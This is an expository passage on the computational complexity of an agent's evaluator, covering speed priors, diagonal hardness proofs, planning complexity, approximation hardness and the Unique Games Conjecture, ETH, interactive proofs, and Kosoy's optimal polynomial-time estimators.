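For random data, the results cover sources that are estimable in polynomial time, meaning that a polynomial-time program can compute the source's probabilities up to a constant factor. Let L be the expected number of errors, over the first n bits, of a predictor that knows the source. Filan and colleagues prove that $S_{Kt}$ makes at most

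$$2D+2\sqrt{L\,D}$$

more errors in expectation, where D grows at most in proportion to log n. The constant of proportionality depends on the source. If the informed predictor makes 100,000 errors in a million bits and D is 50, $S_{Kt}$ makes at most about 4,600 more.

The proof uses a standard data compression method to show that, for a source μ of this kind, any output x has a program of about $-\log_2\mu(x)$ bits that reconstructs it in polynomial time. $S_{Kt}(x)$ is therefore at least μ(x) divided by a polynomial in n. The logarithm of that polynomial bounds the regret, just as a starting weight bounds the regret in a mixture.

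The proof fails for $S_{\text{Fast}}$ because counting length twice replaces μ(x) with its square. This makes no difference if the source is deterministic, since μ(x) is then 1. For n fair coin flips, μ(x) is $2^{-n}$, so squaring it gives a regret bound of n bits, which is too weak to guarantee anything.

$S_{\text{Fast}}$ might make overconfident forecasts on random sources. As a rough calculation, if it weights strings by the squares of their true probabilities, a bit that is 1 with probability 0.7 gets weights of 0.49 for a 1 and 0.09 for a 0, which rescale to a forecast of about 0.84 for a 1. Filan and colleagues suspected, but did not prove, that $S_{\text{Fast}}$ has no guarantee like the one for $S_{Kt}$ on random sources. No later work seems to have settled the question.

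### Computing them with a known error

After k phases of FAST, the programs that have not yet contributed to $S_{\text{Fast}}(x)$ can add at most $2^{-k}$. An algorithm can therefore run more phases until this remainder is below, say, a tenth of the total found so far, and then stop with a known error. This is impossible for M. Every n-bit string has a program that spells it out, so $S_{\text{Fast}}(x)$ is never much below $2^{-2n}$, and slightly more than 2n phases are enough, which takes time exponential in n.

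$S_{Kt}$ takes far longer to compute, because long programs can contribute a lot if there are enough of them. If all $2^{k+1}$ programs of k+1 bits printed x as soon as they had been read, after k+1 steps, together they would add 1/(k+1). The remainder after k phases may therefore shrink only about as fast as 2/k, so the number of phases needed is itself exponential in n, which makes the computing time doubly exponential.

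The difference is already huge for a 10-bit string. Ignoring polynomial factors, approximating $S_{\text{Fast}}$ with an error of at most 10% takes 24 phases, or about 770 million steps. Approximating $S_{Kt}$ equally well takes about 20,000 phases, and the number of steps has more than 6,000 digits.

Both $S_{\text{Fast}}$ and $S_{Kt}$ are easier to compute on sequences that are easy to generate, because such data have a high probability under the prior and the remainder becomes relatively small after fewer phases. Filan and colleagues show that, along a sequence that some program p prints in polynomial time, $S_{\text{Fast}}$ takes polynomial time and $S_{Kt}$ takes exponential time. However, the polynomial includes a constant factor of about $2^{2|p|}$, which is around $10^{60}$ for a 100-bit program.

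These priors are for passive prediction, but an evaluator of actions could weight its environments the same way. For an agent with a finite lifetime, the verdict on an action would then take a finite number of steps to calculate from probabilities with known errors. So the penalty makes the verdict computable to any accuracy, though the calculation still has to cover AIXI's whole tree of futures.

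### Why they can't be fast

Filan and colleagues also prove that no polynomial-time program approximates either prior to within a fixed relative error. A slight variation of their proof covers any constant factor. Let S be either prior, and suppose that a polynomial-time program A always outputs a number between half of S(x) and twice S(x). Build a sequence as follows:

1. Run A on the record so far followed by a 0, and on the record followed by a 1.
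2. Add the bit for which A's output is lower, or a 0 if the outputs are equal.
3. Repeat forever.

A may overestimate one option by a factor of 2 and underestimate the other by a factor of 2, so the true weight of the added bit is at most four times that of the other. The two weights add up to at most the weight of the record, so each added bit reduces S to at most 4/5 of its previous value. After 1,000 bits, S is below $10^{-96}$, and it keeps falling exponentially.

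But the three steps form a program that prints the sequence in polynomial time. S includes that program's contribution, so S can't fall faster than one divided by some polynomial. This contradiction shows that A cannot exist. Replacing the factor 2 with another constant only changes 4/5 to another fraction below one.

The proof is Putnam's diagonal argument with a time limit. Filan and colleagues observe that M and both speed priors each succeed on a class of sequences and therefore lie outside that class. M learns the computable sequences, so it is not computable. The speed priors learn the polynomial-time sequences, so they do not run in polynomial time. The same pattern holds for any class broad enough to include the sequence produced by repeatedly running one of its predictors and taking the opposite of each prediction.

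One example is the class of primitive-recursive functions, which programs can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before each loop starts. Such programs always finish, and another program can list them all. *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (2026) constructs a predictor that competes with the whole class and proves a separation between it and each predictor in the class.

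A class whose predictors may stop making predictions can be an exception to the pattern and contain a mixture of all its members, as M's class does. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* (Hutter, 2005) compares M's class with others that are easier or harder to compute.

### Fixing the limit in advance

A predictor can run in polynomial time if it covers a smaller class of sources. Vladimir Vovk proved this in 1989 for sources whose probabilities a program can compute within a fixed polynomial time while reading only about $\log n$ bits of its instructions for data of length $n$. If the limit is $2\log_2 n$ bits, there are only $n^2$ possible sets of instructions to consider, or a million for $n = 1,000$.

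Filan and colleagues point out that Vovk's predictor may fail on a source that needs a larger polynomial than the one chosen. $S_{Kt}$ covers every polynomial at once but takes more computing time. Vovk's approach looks better for a practical agent, since the agent has a time limit anyway and can choose a predictor that fits within it.

Recent research has also mostly used fixed limits. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) describes a version of Solomonoff prediction that gives a universal machine random bits and stops it after t steps. Conditioning directly on a long record can take exponential time, even if a program of only s bits generated it. A method by Shuichi Hirahara and Mikito Nanashima avoids this by dividing the record into large blocks. The machine may consult all the completed blocks as background information, so the predictor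 conditions only on the unfinished one. Roughly, this spreads the difficulty of the whole record, at most about s bits, over many blocks, so most blocks have only a small share.

The method needs much more data than the unbounded version. Suppose s is 100 and the agent predicts one bit at a time, and its forecasts should be within 0.1 of the truth in 90% of positions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the unbounded predictor needs about $10^5$ bits, and the time-limited one about $10^{13}$. The method also requires a fast program that can distinguish strings with short, fast programs from strings with no short program. Standard cryptographic assumptions rule out such a program. *Learning with Simulators* (2026) reduces another computational requirement by drawing approximate samples from a time-limited universal distribution, so its learner never has to compute the probabilities.

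### A different evaluator

A speed prior can be computed because it gives less weight to worlds that take longer to compute. This changes the question the evaluator answers, so an accurate estimate of the new verdict may be a bad estimate of the old one.

Suppose that only two programs explain an agent's data, a 20-bit program that took $2^{60}$ steps to print the data and a 40-bit program that took $2^{10}$. The slow program prints a 1 next and the fast one prints a 0. A bet pays 1 if the next bit is 1 and nothing otherwise. The bet is worth about 0.999999 under the Solomonoff prior and about 0.000000001 under $S_{Kt}$. Computing $S_{Kt}$ to more digits brings the agent's estimate closer to the second value, not to the Solomonoff value.

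The two verdicts can be closer in some worlds. On a deterministic sequence, $S_{Kt}$ makes at most $|p|+\log_2 t$ errors, where $t$ is the time that program $p$ takes to print the first $n$ bits. Even if $t$ is $2^{\sqrt n}$, which grows faster than any polynomial, the limit for a million bits is 1,000 errors plus the length of the program. The guarantee is useless when $t$ grows as fast as $2^n$.

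Bets on whether programs halt within a time limit could form such a sequence. Let a fixed rule pick one program of each length $n$, and let the $n$th bit be 1 if that program halts within $2^n$ steps. A short program can print these bits, so the Solomonoff prior soon stops making mistakes. But running the first $n$ programs to their limits takes about $2^{n+1}$ steps, and if no method is much faster, the bound for $S_{Kt}$ allows an error on every bit.

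$S_{Kt}$ also gives worlds low probability just for lasting a long time. Printing n bits takes at least n steps, so all strings of n bits together have a probability of at most 1/n. Before seeing any data, an evaluator with this prior gives the data at most a one in a million chance of continuing for a million bits. If it treats the missing probability as a chance that the environment ends, as Leike and Hutter's recursive definition of value does, this lowers the value of distant rewards. Rescaling the forecasts to add up to one would avoid this.

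A speed prior also affects how much an agent expects from further investigation. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) compares, under three priors, the chance that a stalled search for better compression will make further progress. Under the speed prior, this chance is about zero. An agent that accepted this estimate would have little reason to look for a deeper explanation that takes longer to run.

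### Is the world cheap to compute?

In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber (2003) defends the speed prior as a claim about the world. If a machine computes our universe, he argues, it probably has limited resources, and some universes take much more computation than others. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* adds that a programmer who wanted to run every possible universe would sensibly use FAST. Most copies of any observer would then be in universes that are quick to compute. The known laws of physics partly fit this picture, since each part of space seems to interact mainly with its neighbours, and many simple processors could perhaps simulate the universe.

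Schmidhuber acknowledges that his assumption is stronger than Solomonoff's. Solomonoff assumes only that a program can compute the probabilities, so the data themselves may be random, whereas Schmidhuber assumes that the data are not random at all. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* therefore predicts that a short, fast program determines when each neutron decays and how each quantum measurement turns out. Schmidhuber concedes that this goes against mainstream physics. The prediction is hard to refute because there is no known limit on how long it might take to find the program.

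$S_{Kt}$ does not depend on this claim, because its guarantee covers random sources. It still requires the probabilities to be quick to compute, and those of quantum physics may not be. With known methods, an ordinary computer needs about $2^{100}$ numbers to describe the state of 100 interacting two-state particles in general. A quantum computer could simulate many such systems efficiently, so whether a world counts as quick to compute can depend on the kind of reference machine we choose.

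An agent with a deadline may be unable to run a program for $2^{60}$ steps, but that doesn't justify treating slow explanations as unlikely, as speed priors do, because the deadline is not evidence about how the world works. In the example with two programs, an agent that can't find out what the slow program prints next has reason to be unsure about the next bit, yet $S_{Kt}$ makes the agent almost certain that it is 0.

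## If the verdict can be computed, how long does it take to compute or approximate?

Giving slow programs less weight doesn't help an agent that has to judge one of them. The agent can settle the timed bet by running the program for up to $2^n$ steps, and no method that is always right can be much faster. This follows from the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 without any unproved assumption.

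### Thinking for as long as the evaluator

The proof is a diagonal argument with a deadline. Suppose an agent A always answers the timed bet correctly. Build an n-bit program q that contains a copy of A and works as follows:

1. Write out q's own text. (A program can do this, just as some programs print themselves.)
2. Run A on the question of whether q halts within $2^n$ steps.
3. If A answers "yes", loop forever. If A answers "no", halt at once.

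A can't correctly answer "yes", because q would then loop forever. So A answers "no", and q halts as soon as it has the answer. "No" is correct only if q has already run for more than $2^n$ steps by then. Writing out the text takes few steps, so A must have used almost all of them. Unlike in the reactive bet, A has one way to win, which is to keep computing until q has passed its deadline.

We can make q as long as we like by adding unused text, so for every length n above some minimum, there is a program on which A takes nearly $2^n$ steps. Accepting a small error doesn't help, since rounding the estimate would still settle the bet. The same proof works for other time limits. With a limit of $n^3$ steps, the bet is feasible, but no agent that is always right can settle it in $n^2$ steps.

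The minimum length is roughly the length of A, since q contains A. An agent could therefore store the verdicts on all 60-bit programs in a table, but the table would take up $2^{60}$ bits, about 144 million gigabytes, and someone would first have to run the programs. The theorem also allows A to be fast on most programs, as long as it is slow on some.

### The cost of judging plans

In planning, the difficulty usually comes from the number of possible futures. How fast that number grows depends on what the agent can see, and the cost of a verdict also depends on how the input describes the environment:

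| What the agent sees | Description of the environment | Horizon | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current state | Table of all states | m cycles, written as m ones, or infinite | P-complete |
| The current state | Table of all states | m cycles, with m written in digits | EXP-complete |
| The current state | Rules about yes-or-no variables | No limit | EXP-complete |
| Partial signals | Table of all hidden states | m cycles, written as m ones | PSPACE-complete |
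| Partial signals | Table of all hidden states | Infinite | Undecidable |

The first three rows are about Markov decision processes, which have a finite number of states. Each action in each state has a known reward and known probabilities of leading to each next state. The agent can plan backwards, starting with the best reward available in each state in the last cycle. It then works back one cycle at a time, adding each action's reward to the average value of the states that might follow and keeping the highest total for each state. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 cycles, this takes about a billion multiplications. The calculation stays this small because all histories that end in the same state can share it. AIXI treats every history separately, so its tree had $2^{60}$ futures after only 30 cycles.

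Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that this problem is P-complete, meaning it is one of the hardest problems in P. An agent with many processors probably can't solve it dramatically faster than an agent with one.

"Feasible" here means feasible relative to the size of a table that lists every state. Sixty yes-or-no variables describe $2^{60}$ states in a few lines, and Michael Littman showed in 1997 that planning from such a description is EXP-complete, which puts it provably outside P by the time hierarchy theorem. The complexity also depends on how the horizon is written. A horizon of a million cycles takes seven digits, but a million symbols if written as a row of ones. In 2019, Nikhil Balaji and colleagues proved that computing an optimal policy for a horizon written in digits is EXP-complete.

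If the agent sees only partial signals, two histories that end in the same hidden state may leave it with different beliefs, so it can't treat them as the same. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis used a game about a logical formula to show how much this matters. Suppose the formula has 60 variables and 100 clauses, and a clause is true if at least one of its variables has the value the clause specifies. The environment first picks one clause in secret. The variables are then set one at a time, alternately by the agent and by a coin flip that the agent can see. At the end, the agent gets a reward of 1 if the chosen clause is true.

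The environment only has to track which clause it picked, which variable comes next and whether the clause is true yet, so about 12,000 hidden states are enough. The agent doesn't know which clause was picked, so to be certain of the reward it needs a strategy that makes all 100 clauses true however the coin lands. Deciding whether such a strategy exists is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. A polynomial amount of memory is enough because the agent can explore the tree one branch at a time. Leike and Hutter mention that planning remains PSPACE-complete even when actions can't change the hidden state, as with a doctor who can only order tests.

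Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that, with an infinite horizon, no program can always decide whether some plan reaches a goal with a probability above a given threshold. This holds even if the agent is blind, so that a plan is a fixed series of actions. In the proof, the environment rewards a series that spells out a program's complete run, from start to halt. The environment has too little memory to check a long run exactly, but it can use coin flips to detect errors with high probability. A good plan then exists exactly if the program halts, so the problem is the same as in the open bet.

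### Approximate plans

Accepting an approximate answer often doesn't make planning easier. In Madani, Hanks and Condon's problem, no program can distinguish environments where some plan succeeds with probability above 0.99 from those where every plan succeeds with probability below 0.01. For the PSPACE-complete case, with the same kind of table and a short horizon, Christopher Lusena, Judy Goldsmith and Martin Mundhenk proved in 2001 that no polynomial-time method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best plan's value, unless P = PSPACE.

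Discounting lets a program approximate the value despite the infinite horizon. If each cycle's reward counts for 1% less than the one before, everything after the first 459 cycles makes up less than 1% of the total weight. A program can ignore those later cycles and search all plans for the first 459, which gives the value to within 0.01. An approximate comparison with a threshold is therefore computable, although the exact comparison is still undecidable. The search is extremely slow, because with two possible signals per cycle there are more than $2^{458}$ histories to plan for.

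### Averages are cheap to estimate

Judging one fixed plan is much easier than finding the best one. If the agent has a fast simulator of the environment, it can run the plan many times and average the rewards. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits the error. If each run yields a total between 0 and 1, the average of N independent runs differs from the true value V by ε or more with probability at most

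$$2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$$

For an error below 0.01 with 95% confidence, 18,445 runs are enough, whether there are two possible futures or $2^{60}$. Raising the confidence to 99.9999% takes about four times as many runs, but making the error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many.

The scale from 0 to 1 is essential. Suppose an action gains 1, except that with probability one in a billion it loses 2 billion. Its expected value is about −1. An agent that samples it 18,445 times has less than a 1 in 50,000 chance of seeing the loss, so it will almost certainly estimate the value at exactly 1. It would need about 3 billion samples for a 95% chance of seeing the loss. If the agent knows which cases cause the loss, it can simulate them on purpose and weight them by their probability, but it can't rely on random sampling to find them.

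Sampling can take far less computation than exact calculation. Suppose n workers must each take one of n jobs, and a table shows who can do what. The number of ways to fill all the jobs is called the permanent of the table. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* notes that the permanent of a 13-by-13 table is a sum of more than six billion terms. The proof that VP ≠ VNP shows that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent exactly. Yet in 2001 Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda found a randomised method that, with high probability, estimates the permanent of any such table to within 1% in polynomial time.

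Comparing a few plans by sampling also takes little computation. To estimate the values of a million plans, with 95% confidence that every estimate is within 0.01, the agent needs about 87,500 runs of each plan. But a plan for a partially observed environment has to specify an action for every possible series of signals. With two signals and two actions, the number of plans for 30 cycles has more than 300 million digits, so the agent can't sample them all, though it can evaluate any one of them.

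### The best available action is hard to estimate

The same problem arises when the agent can calculate each action's worth exactly. Suppose it must set each switch in a row on or off, given a list of clauses. Each clause names three different switches and a position for each. A setting satisfies the clause if at least one of those switches is in its named position, and the setting's worth is the fraction of clauses it satisfies. Finding the best setting is the version of MAX-3SAT in which every clause has exactly three variables.

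A random setting violates a clause only if all three switches are wrong, which happens with probability 1/8, so random settings satisfy 7/8 of the clauses on average. The agent can guarantee at least 7/8 by setting the switches one at a time, each time choosing the position that gives the higher average over random settings of the remaining switches, because this average starts at 7/8 and never falls.

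Improving on this is hard. In 1997, Johan Håstad proved that for any ε > 0, it is NP-hard (at least as hard as the NP-complete problems) to tell lists in which some setting satisfies every clause from lists in which no setting satisfies more than a fraction 7/8 + ε. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time agent can guarantee a fraction 7/8 + ε of the best worth, for any fixed ε > 0. An agent that has satisfied 880 of 1,000 clauses knows what its setting is worth, but in general it can't find out quickly whether another setting satisfies all 1,000 or whether hardly any improvement is possible.

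Håstad's proof builds on the PCP theorem of 1992, which provides a way to rewrite a logical formula so that, if the original can't be fully satisfied, every setting of the new formula's variables violates at least a fixed fraction of its clauses. This holds even if the original can be satisfied except for a single clause. If the new formula could also fall short by only one clause, an approximate answer would not show whether the original can be satisfied.

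Another much-studied problem, Max-Cut, asks for a split of a network's nodes into two groups that puts as many links as possible between the groups. A random split gets half of all the links on average. Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a much better method in 1995:

1. Give each node a direction in a space of many dimensions, choosing the directions so that linked nodes point as far apart as possible. A link whose ends are at an angle θ scores $(1-\cos\theta)/2$.
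2. Cut the space in half through the centre, at random. The nodes on each side form a group.

An ordinary split is the special case in which every node points in one of two opposite directions, so the best total score in step 1 is at least the number of links cut by the best split. The random cut separates two linked nodes with probability θ/π, where θ is the angle between their directions. At the worst angle, about 134 degrees, a link scores 0.847 and has a 0.744 chance of being cut. The ratio of chance to score there is about 0.878, so on average the method cuts at least 0.878 times as many links as the best split.

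For decades, nobody knew whether a polynomial-time method could approximate Max-Cut to a ratio better than 0.878. *On the Hardness of $4$-to-$1$ Games with Perfect Completeness* (2026) gives 16/17, about 0.941, as the lowest ratio at which anyone had proved the approximation NP-hard by the usual techniques. Hardness results for ratios between 0.878 and 0.941 depended on the Unique Games Conjecture.

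### The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture

In a unique game, the agent gives each node of a network one label from a fixed set. Each link has a rule under which the label at one end determines the label at the other. If some labelling obeys every rule, the agent can easily find one by trying each label on one node and following the links from there. But if the best labelling breaks even 1% of the rules, one broken rule near the start can make every label after it wrong.

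Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that for any small ε and δ, and a large enough set of labels, it is NP-hard to tell games in which some labelling obeys a fraction 1 − ε of the rules from games in which no labelling obeys more than a fraction δ. Khot and colleagues later showed that if the conjecture is true, 0.878 is the best possible ratio for Max-Cut. According to *New series of proofs toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018), the conjecture would also identify the best algorithm for every problem of satisfying as many constraints as possible. The article also reports that some researchers had expected the conjecture to be refuted, until four papers brought the field about halfway to a proof.

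OpenAI released a complete proof on 6 October 2026. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) describes it as a polynomial-time translation from 3-SAT to unique games. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some setting of the variables satisfies every clause in a list of three-variable clauses. If the formula is satisfiable, some labelling satisfies at least a 1 − ε fraction of the rules in the resulting game; otherwise, no labelling satisfies more than a δ fraction. Much of the proof extends existing methods for testing whether a labelling has a hidden structure. The new part is a kind of random noise that an honest labelling almost always survives but that these tests can still use to detect a dishonest one. The release includes a formal version of the full statement in the proof-checking language Lean.

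Beating 0.878 for Max-Cut by any fixed margin is therefore NP-hard. Vertex Cover asks for the smallest set of nodes that touches every link. A simple method finds a set at most twice as large as necessary, and no polynomial-time method can guarantee a fixed ratio below 2 unless P = NP. Before the proof, the corresponding result without the conjecture ruled out only fixed ratios below $\sqrt2$, about 1.41.

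No one knows whether P = NP. If P = NP, an agent could find the best switch settings and the best split of a network in polynomial time, so none of these thresholds would apply. Even then, the timed bet would still take nearly $2^n$ steps.

### How slow is "not polynomial"?

Even if P ≠ NP, an NP-hard problem might take only slightly more than polynomial time. To get stronger lower bounds, researchers long relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT $\neq$ W[1]* (2026) gives the original form, which is that for some constant c > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in $2^{cn}$ steps, even with an extra polynomial factor. A strong version holds, roughly, that when clauses may be longer, no algorithm is much faster than trying every setting of the variables. As recently as January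 2026, *An Invitation to "Fine-grained Complexity of NP-Complete Problems"* (2026) called the strong version well accepted.

Both are false. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released an algorithm that refutes them. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give its running time for any fixed clause length as

$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

The exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n. If we ignore the constant hidden in the O, it is still three quarters of n at $n = 2^{64}$. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this type overtake older ones on general 3-SAT only above about $2^{6000}$ variables. The observable universe has roughly $2^{266}$ atoms, so no agent will save time this way without a better algorithm.

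The new algorithms also have wider theoretical consequences, including a faster way of settling the bet on a program that can guess as it runs. With a limit of $t$ steps, trying every series of yes-or-no guesses can take about $2^t$ runs. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle, 2026) shows that the new algorithms reduce the exponent from $t$ to $t\log\log t/\sqrt{\log t}$, up to a constant factor.

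*Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) points out that Vertex Cover gets a faster algorithm, but that no comparable one is known for several NP-complete problems whose solutions must form a connected piece of the network. The natural way to express connectedness in a formula uses about $n\log n$ variables, which is enough to outweigh the small saving in the exponent.

Hundreds of lower bounds had assumed ETH. Brunner and colleagues show that many still hold in a slightly weaker form under an older assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. It rules out, for every ε > 0, algorithms that decide every logical formula of length L in $2^{L^{1-\varepsilon}}$ steps. The new algorithms don't violate this hypothesis, because they divide the exponent by something like $\sqrt{\log n}$, which grows more slowly than any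 fixed positive power of n.

If a fast translation turns formulas of size s into instances of another problem, each of size about $s^b$, the Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out solving that problem's instances of size N in $2^{N^{1/b-\varepsilon}}$ steps. For the shortest tour through N points in the plane, b is 2. With a million points and ε = 0.01, the exponent in this bound is about 870, compared with 1,000 under ETH, ignoring constants. Approximation is also slow under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, because it takes more than $2^{m^{1-\varepsilon}}$ steps to distinguish satisfiable lists of m clauses from lists in which every setting violates at least a certain fixed fraction of the clauses.

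The rule is nearly useless for Unique Games. Xie reports that the exponent b in OpenAI's translation is as large as a tower of powers, so 1/b is almost zero. The exponent could hardly have been small, because Sanjeev Arora, Boaz Barak and David Steurer found a subexponential algorithm for Unique Games in 2010. The proof of the conjecture shows that no polynomial-time agent can do well unless P = NP, but an agent with somewhat more time might do well.

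The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) quotes Paturi as surprised by the refutation of ETH, while Ryan Williams, a long-standing sceptic, felt vindicated. The failure of an assumption after 27 years is a reason to value the few bounds that don't depend on one, such as the bound on the timed bet and the result that planning from compact rules takes more than polynomial time.

### Checking a verdict is easier than computing it

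An agent that can't compute a verdict may still be able to check one. For a problem in NP, a short certificate is enough. For harder problems, a certificate might be far too long to read, but the agent can instead ask questions that a liar can't answer consistently.

Suppose a powerful but untrusted prover claims to know how many settings satisfy a formula. Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found a way to check this in 1989. The agent first turns the formula into a polynomial that equals 1 for satisfying settings and 0 for others. For "x or y", the polynomial is x + y − xy, and its values over the four settings add up to 3. Suppose the prover falsely claims 4:

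1. The agent asks for the sum over y = 0 and y = 1, as a function of x. The true function is x + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. The liar needs them to add up to 4, so it sends 2x + 1.
2. The agent picks a random number for x, say 5. The liar's function gives 11, while the true one gives 6. The liar now has to defend 11.
3. The agent asks for the polynomial at x = 5, as a function of y. The true function is 5 − 4y. The liar needs values at 0 and 1 that add up to 11, so it sends 5 + y.
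4. The agent picks a random number for y, say 3. The liar's function gives 8. The agent works out x + y − xy for itself, gets −7, and rejects the claim.

In each round, the liar escapes only if the agent happens to pick a number at which the false function agrees with the true one. In this example, that number is 0 in both rounds. The agent does the arithmetic modulo a large prime, so it has a huge but finite range of numbers to pick from.

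Each extra variable adds one round. For 60 variables and 100 three-variable clauses, the prover needs to send only about 360 numbers. With a prime of about $2^{61}$, the verifier accepts a false claim with probability less than one in a thousand trillion. Counting the satisfying settings directly could require checking all $2^{60}$ possible settings.

Adi Shamir extended the method shortly afterwards to every question in PSPACE. Extra rounds keep the polynomials simple when "there is" and "for every" alternate. The result is usually written IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of questions that a polynomial-time agent with random numbers can settle by questioning one prover. For example, a prover could convince the agent that some plan in a partially observed environment is worth more than 0.6 over a finite horizon, or that none is. The agent never has to see the plan, which might be too long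 to write down.

The timed bet may lie outside PSPACE, but László Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved in 1990 that two provers are enough for it if they can't communicate while the agent questions them, because the agent can then compare their answers. In 2020, Zhengfeng Ji and colleagues proved that the two provers can convince a polynomial-time agent that a program halts, however long it takes, if they share entangled quantum particles. They can't do the same for every program that never halts.

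All of this depends on the agent having a prover. The prover in the example has to add up values over as many as $2^{60}$ settings, which an agent working alone would have to do itself. If a polynomial-time program could play the prover's part for every PSPACE question, the agent could run both sides of the conversation, and those questions would not be hard for it. The agent also needs random numbers that the prover can't predict. A prover that knew in step 1 that x would be 5 could choose a false function that gives the right value at 5.

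IP = PSPACE also implies that an agent without a prover will have trouble making even rough estimates. The questioning agent's program can be treated as an environment in which the prover's answers are the actions and the reward is 1 if the program accepts the claim. The best policy is then worth 1 if the claim is true and less than 1/3 if it is false. Anyone who could estimate the value of such an environment to within 0.3 in polynomial time could therefore decide every question in PSPACE without a prover. Hoeffding's bound doesn't help, because the agent can sample only policies it can run, and it doesn't have the prover's.

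## What is the best probability a fast agent can give a verdict it cannot compute?

Worst-case bounds show that every fast agent fails on some cases, but not how well an agent can do on typical ones. An agent that can't compute a verdict can still give a probability, and some probabilities are better than others. *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) opens with a friend offering a walker a bet on whether the number plate of a passing car, 7614829, is prime. The walker wins 10 if it is and loses 1 if it isn't, so the bet is worth taking if the probability of a prime is above 1/11, or about 9%.

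Near a large number N, about one number in ln N is prime. For 7,614,829, ln N is about 15.8, so the starting probability is 6.3%. The walker can see that the number is odd and check that neither 3 nor 5 divides it. Ruling out 2, 3 and 5 multiplies the probability by 2, 3/2 and 5/4, raising it to about 24%. (Kosoy rounds 6.3% down to 6% and gets 22%.) The walker takes the bet and loses, because the number is 271 times 28,099, which a computer could have found in an instant.

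### Probabilities for fixed answers

The number is composite, so it is not obvious what the 24% refers to. In classical Bayesian probability, uncertainty is missing information, but the number's digits contain all the information needed to determine whether it is composite. Kosoy instead treats a probability as an approximate answer and judges the method that produced it by its average accuracy over many questions.

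There are 9 million seven-digit numbers, and 2.4 million of them have no factor of 2, 3 or 5. Of those 2.4 million, 586,081 are prime, or 24.4%. An agent that checks only these three divisors can't distinguish the numbers in this group, so it has to state one probability q for all of them. If a fraction s of a group are prime, the average Brier score on that group is

$$s(1-s)+(q-s)^2$$

which is lowest when q equals s. Over all seven-digit numbers, an agent that states 0.244 for this group and 0 for multiples of 2, 3 or 5 averages about 0.049. One that ignores divisors and always states the overall share of primes, 0.065, averages 0.061. The unbounded evaluator scores 0.

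More work lowers the average score but can make an individual estimate worse. If the walker had also ruled out 7, 11 and 13, the probability would have risen to about 33%. By the same rule, it would have passed 60% before dropping to 0 at 271.

This approach requires specifying how the questions are drawn. Kosoy contrasts the number plate with the conjecture that there are no odd perfect numbers, where a bet might never be settled. Other researchers assign probabilities to all the sentences of a formal theory. One such method, logical induction, has guarantees that hold only in the limit.

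### No fast rival does noticeably better

Let f(x) be the verdict on case x, and let $D_k$ be a probability distribution over cases for each size k. A polynomial-time program P is an optimal polynomial-time estimator if, for every polynomial-time rival Q,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_k}\big[(P(x)-f(x))^2\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_k}\big[(Q(x)-f(x))^2\big]+\varepsilon(k)$$

Each side is an average Brier score. The allowance ε(k) may depend on the rival, but it must shrink faster than one over any polynomial as k grows. The definition would be useless without an allowance because a rival can always store the answers to a few cases. Kosoy also studies versions with a looser allowance, random bits, or a short advice string for each size.

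An optimal estimator's errors show no pattern that a fast program could exploit. Suppose a fast program S, with outputs between −1 and 1, did find a pattern, so that the average of (P − f)·S was some number c other than 0. The rival P − cS would then have an average Brier score at least $c^2$ lower than P's. Since no rival can gain more than ε, c is at most $\sqrt\varepsilon$ in size. (The rival has to know c roughly for each size of case, so the proof allows it some advice.)

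Several familiar rules of probability follow, under some conditions on the advice and the size of the errors:

- Calibration: among the cases to which P gives a probability between a and b, the share with the verdict "yes" is also between a and b, up to a small error. Suppose P stated 0.7 on a tenth of all cases and only half of those were "yes". A rival that stated 0.5 there would score 0.004 lower on average.
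- Additivity: if two verdicts can't both be "yes", the sum of their estimates is an optimal estimate of whether either is.
- Conditional probability: dividing the estimate for "A and B" by the estimate for B gives an optimal estimate for A among the cases where B holds, provided that B is not too rare.
- Independence: if knowing one verdict gives a fast program no useful information about another, the product of the two estimates is an optimal estimate for both together. Kosoy proves this for one precise version of the condition.

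The calibration result holds because the cases come from a fixed distribution and can't react to the forecast, as Oakes's weather did.

Two optimal estimators for the same problem must also nearly agree on average. If they differed by 0.2 on every case, averaging their estimates would give a mean squared error 0.01 lower than the average of their two errors, so at least one of them would not be optimal. The best probability a fast agent can give is therefore well defined for a typical case, but not for every case.

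The definition can also give meaning to some counterfactual questions. When B is false but fast programs can't tell, optimal estimators still nearly agree on the probability of A given B, under suitable conditions. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a false mathematical statement, so asking what would follow from B would have no useful answer.

### When an optimal estimator exists

With a looser allowance and enough advice, every problem, including the open bet, has an optimal estimator. For each case size and time limit, some program of at most a given length has the lowest average score, and the advice is the text of that program. Kosoy calls this construction "rather trivial". The advice may be impossible to compute.

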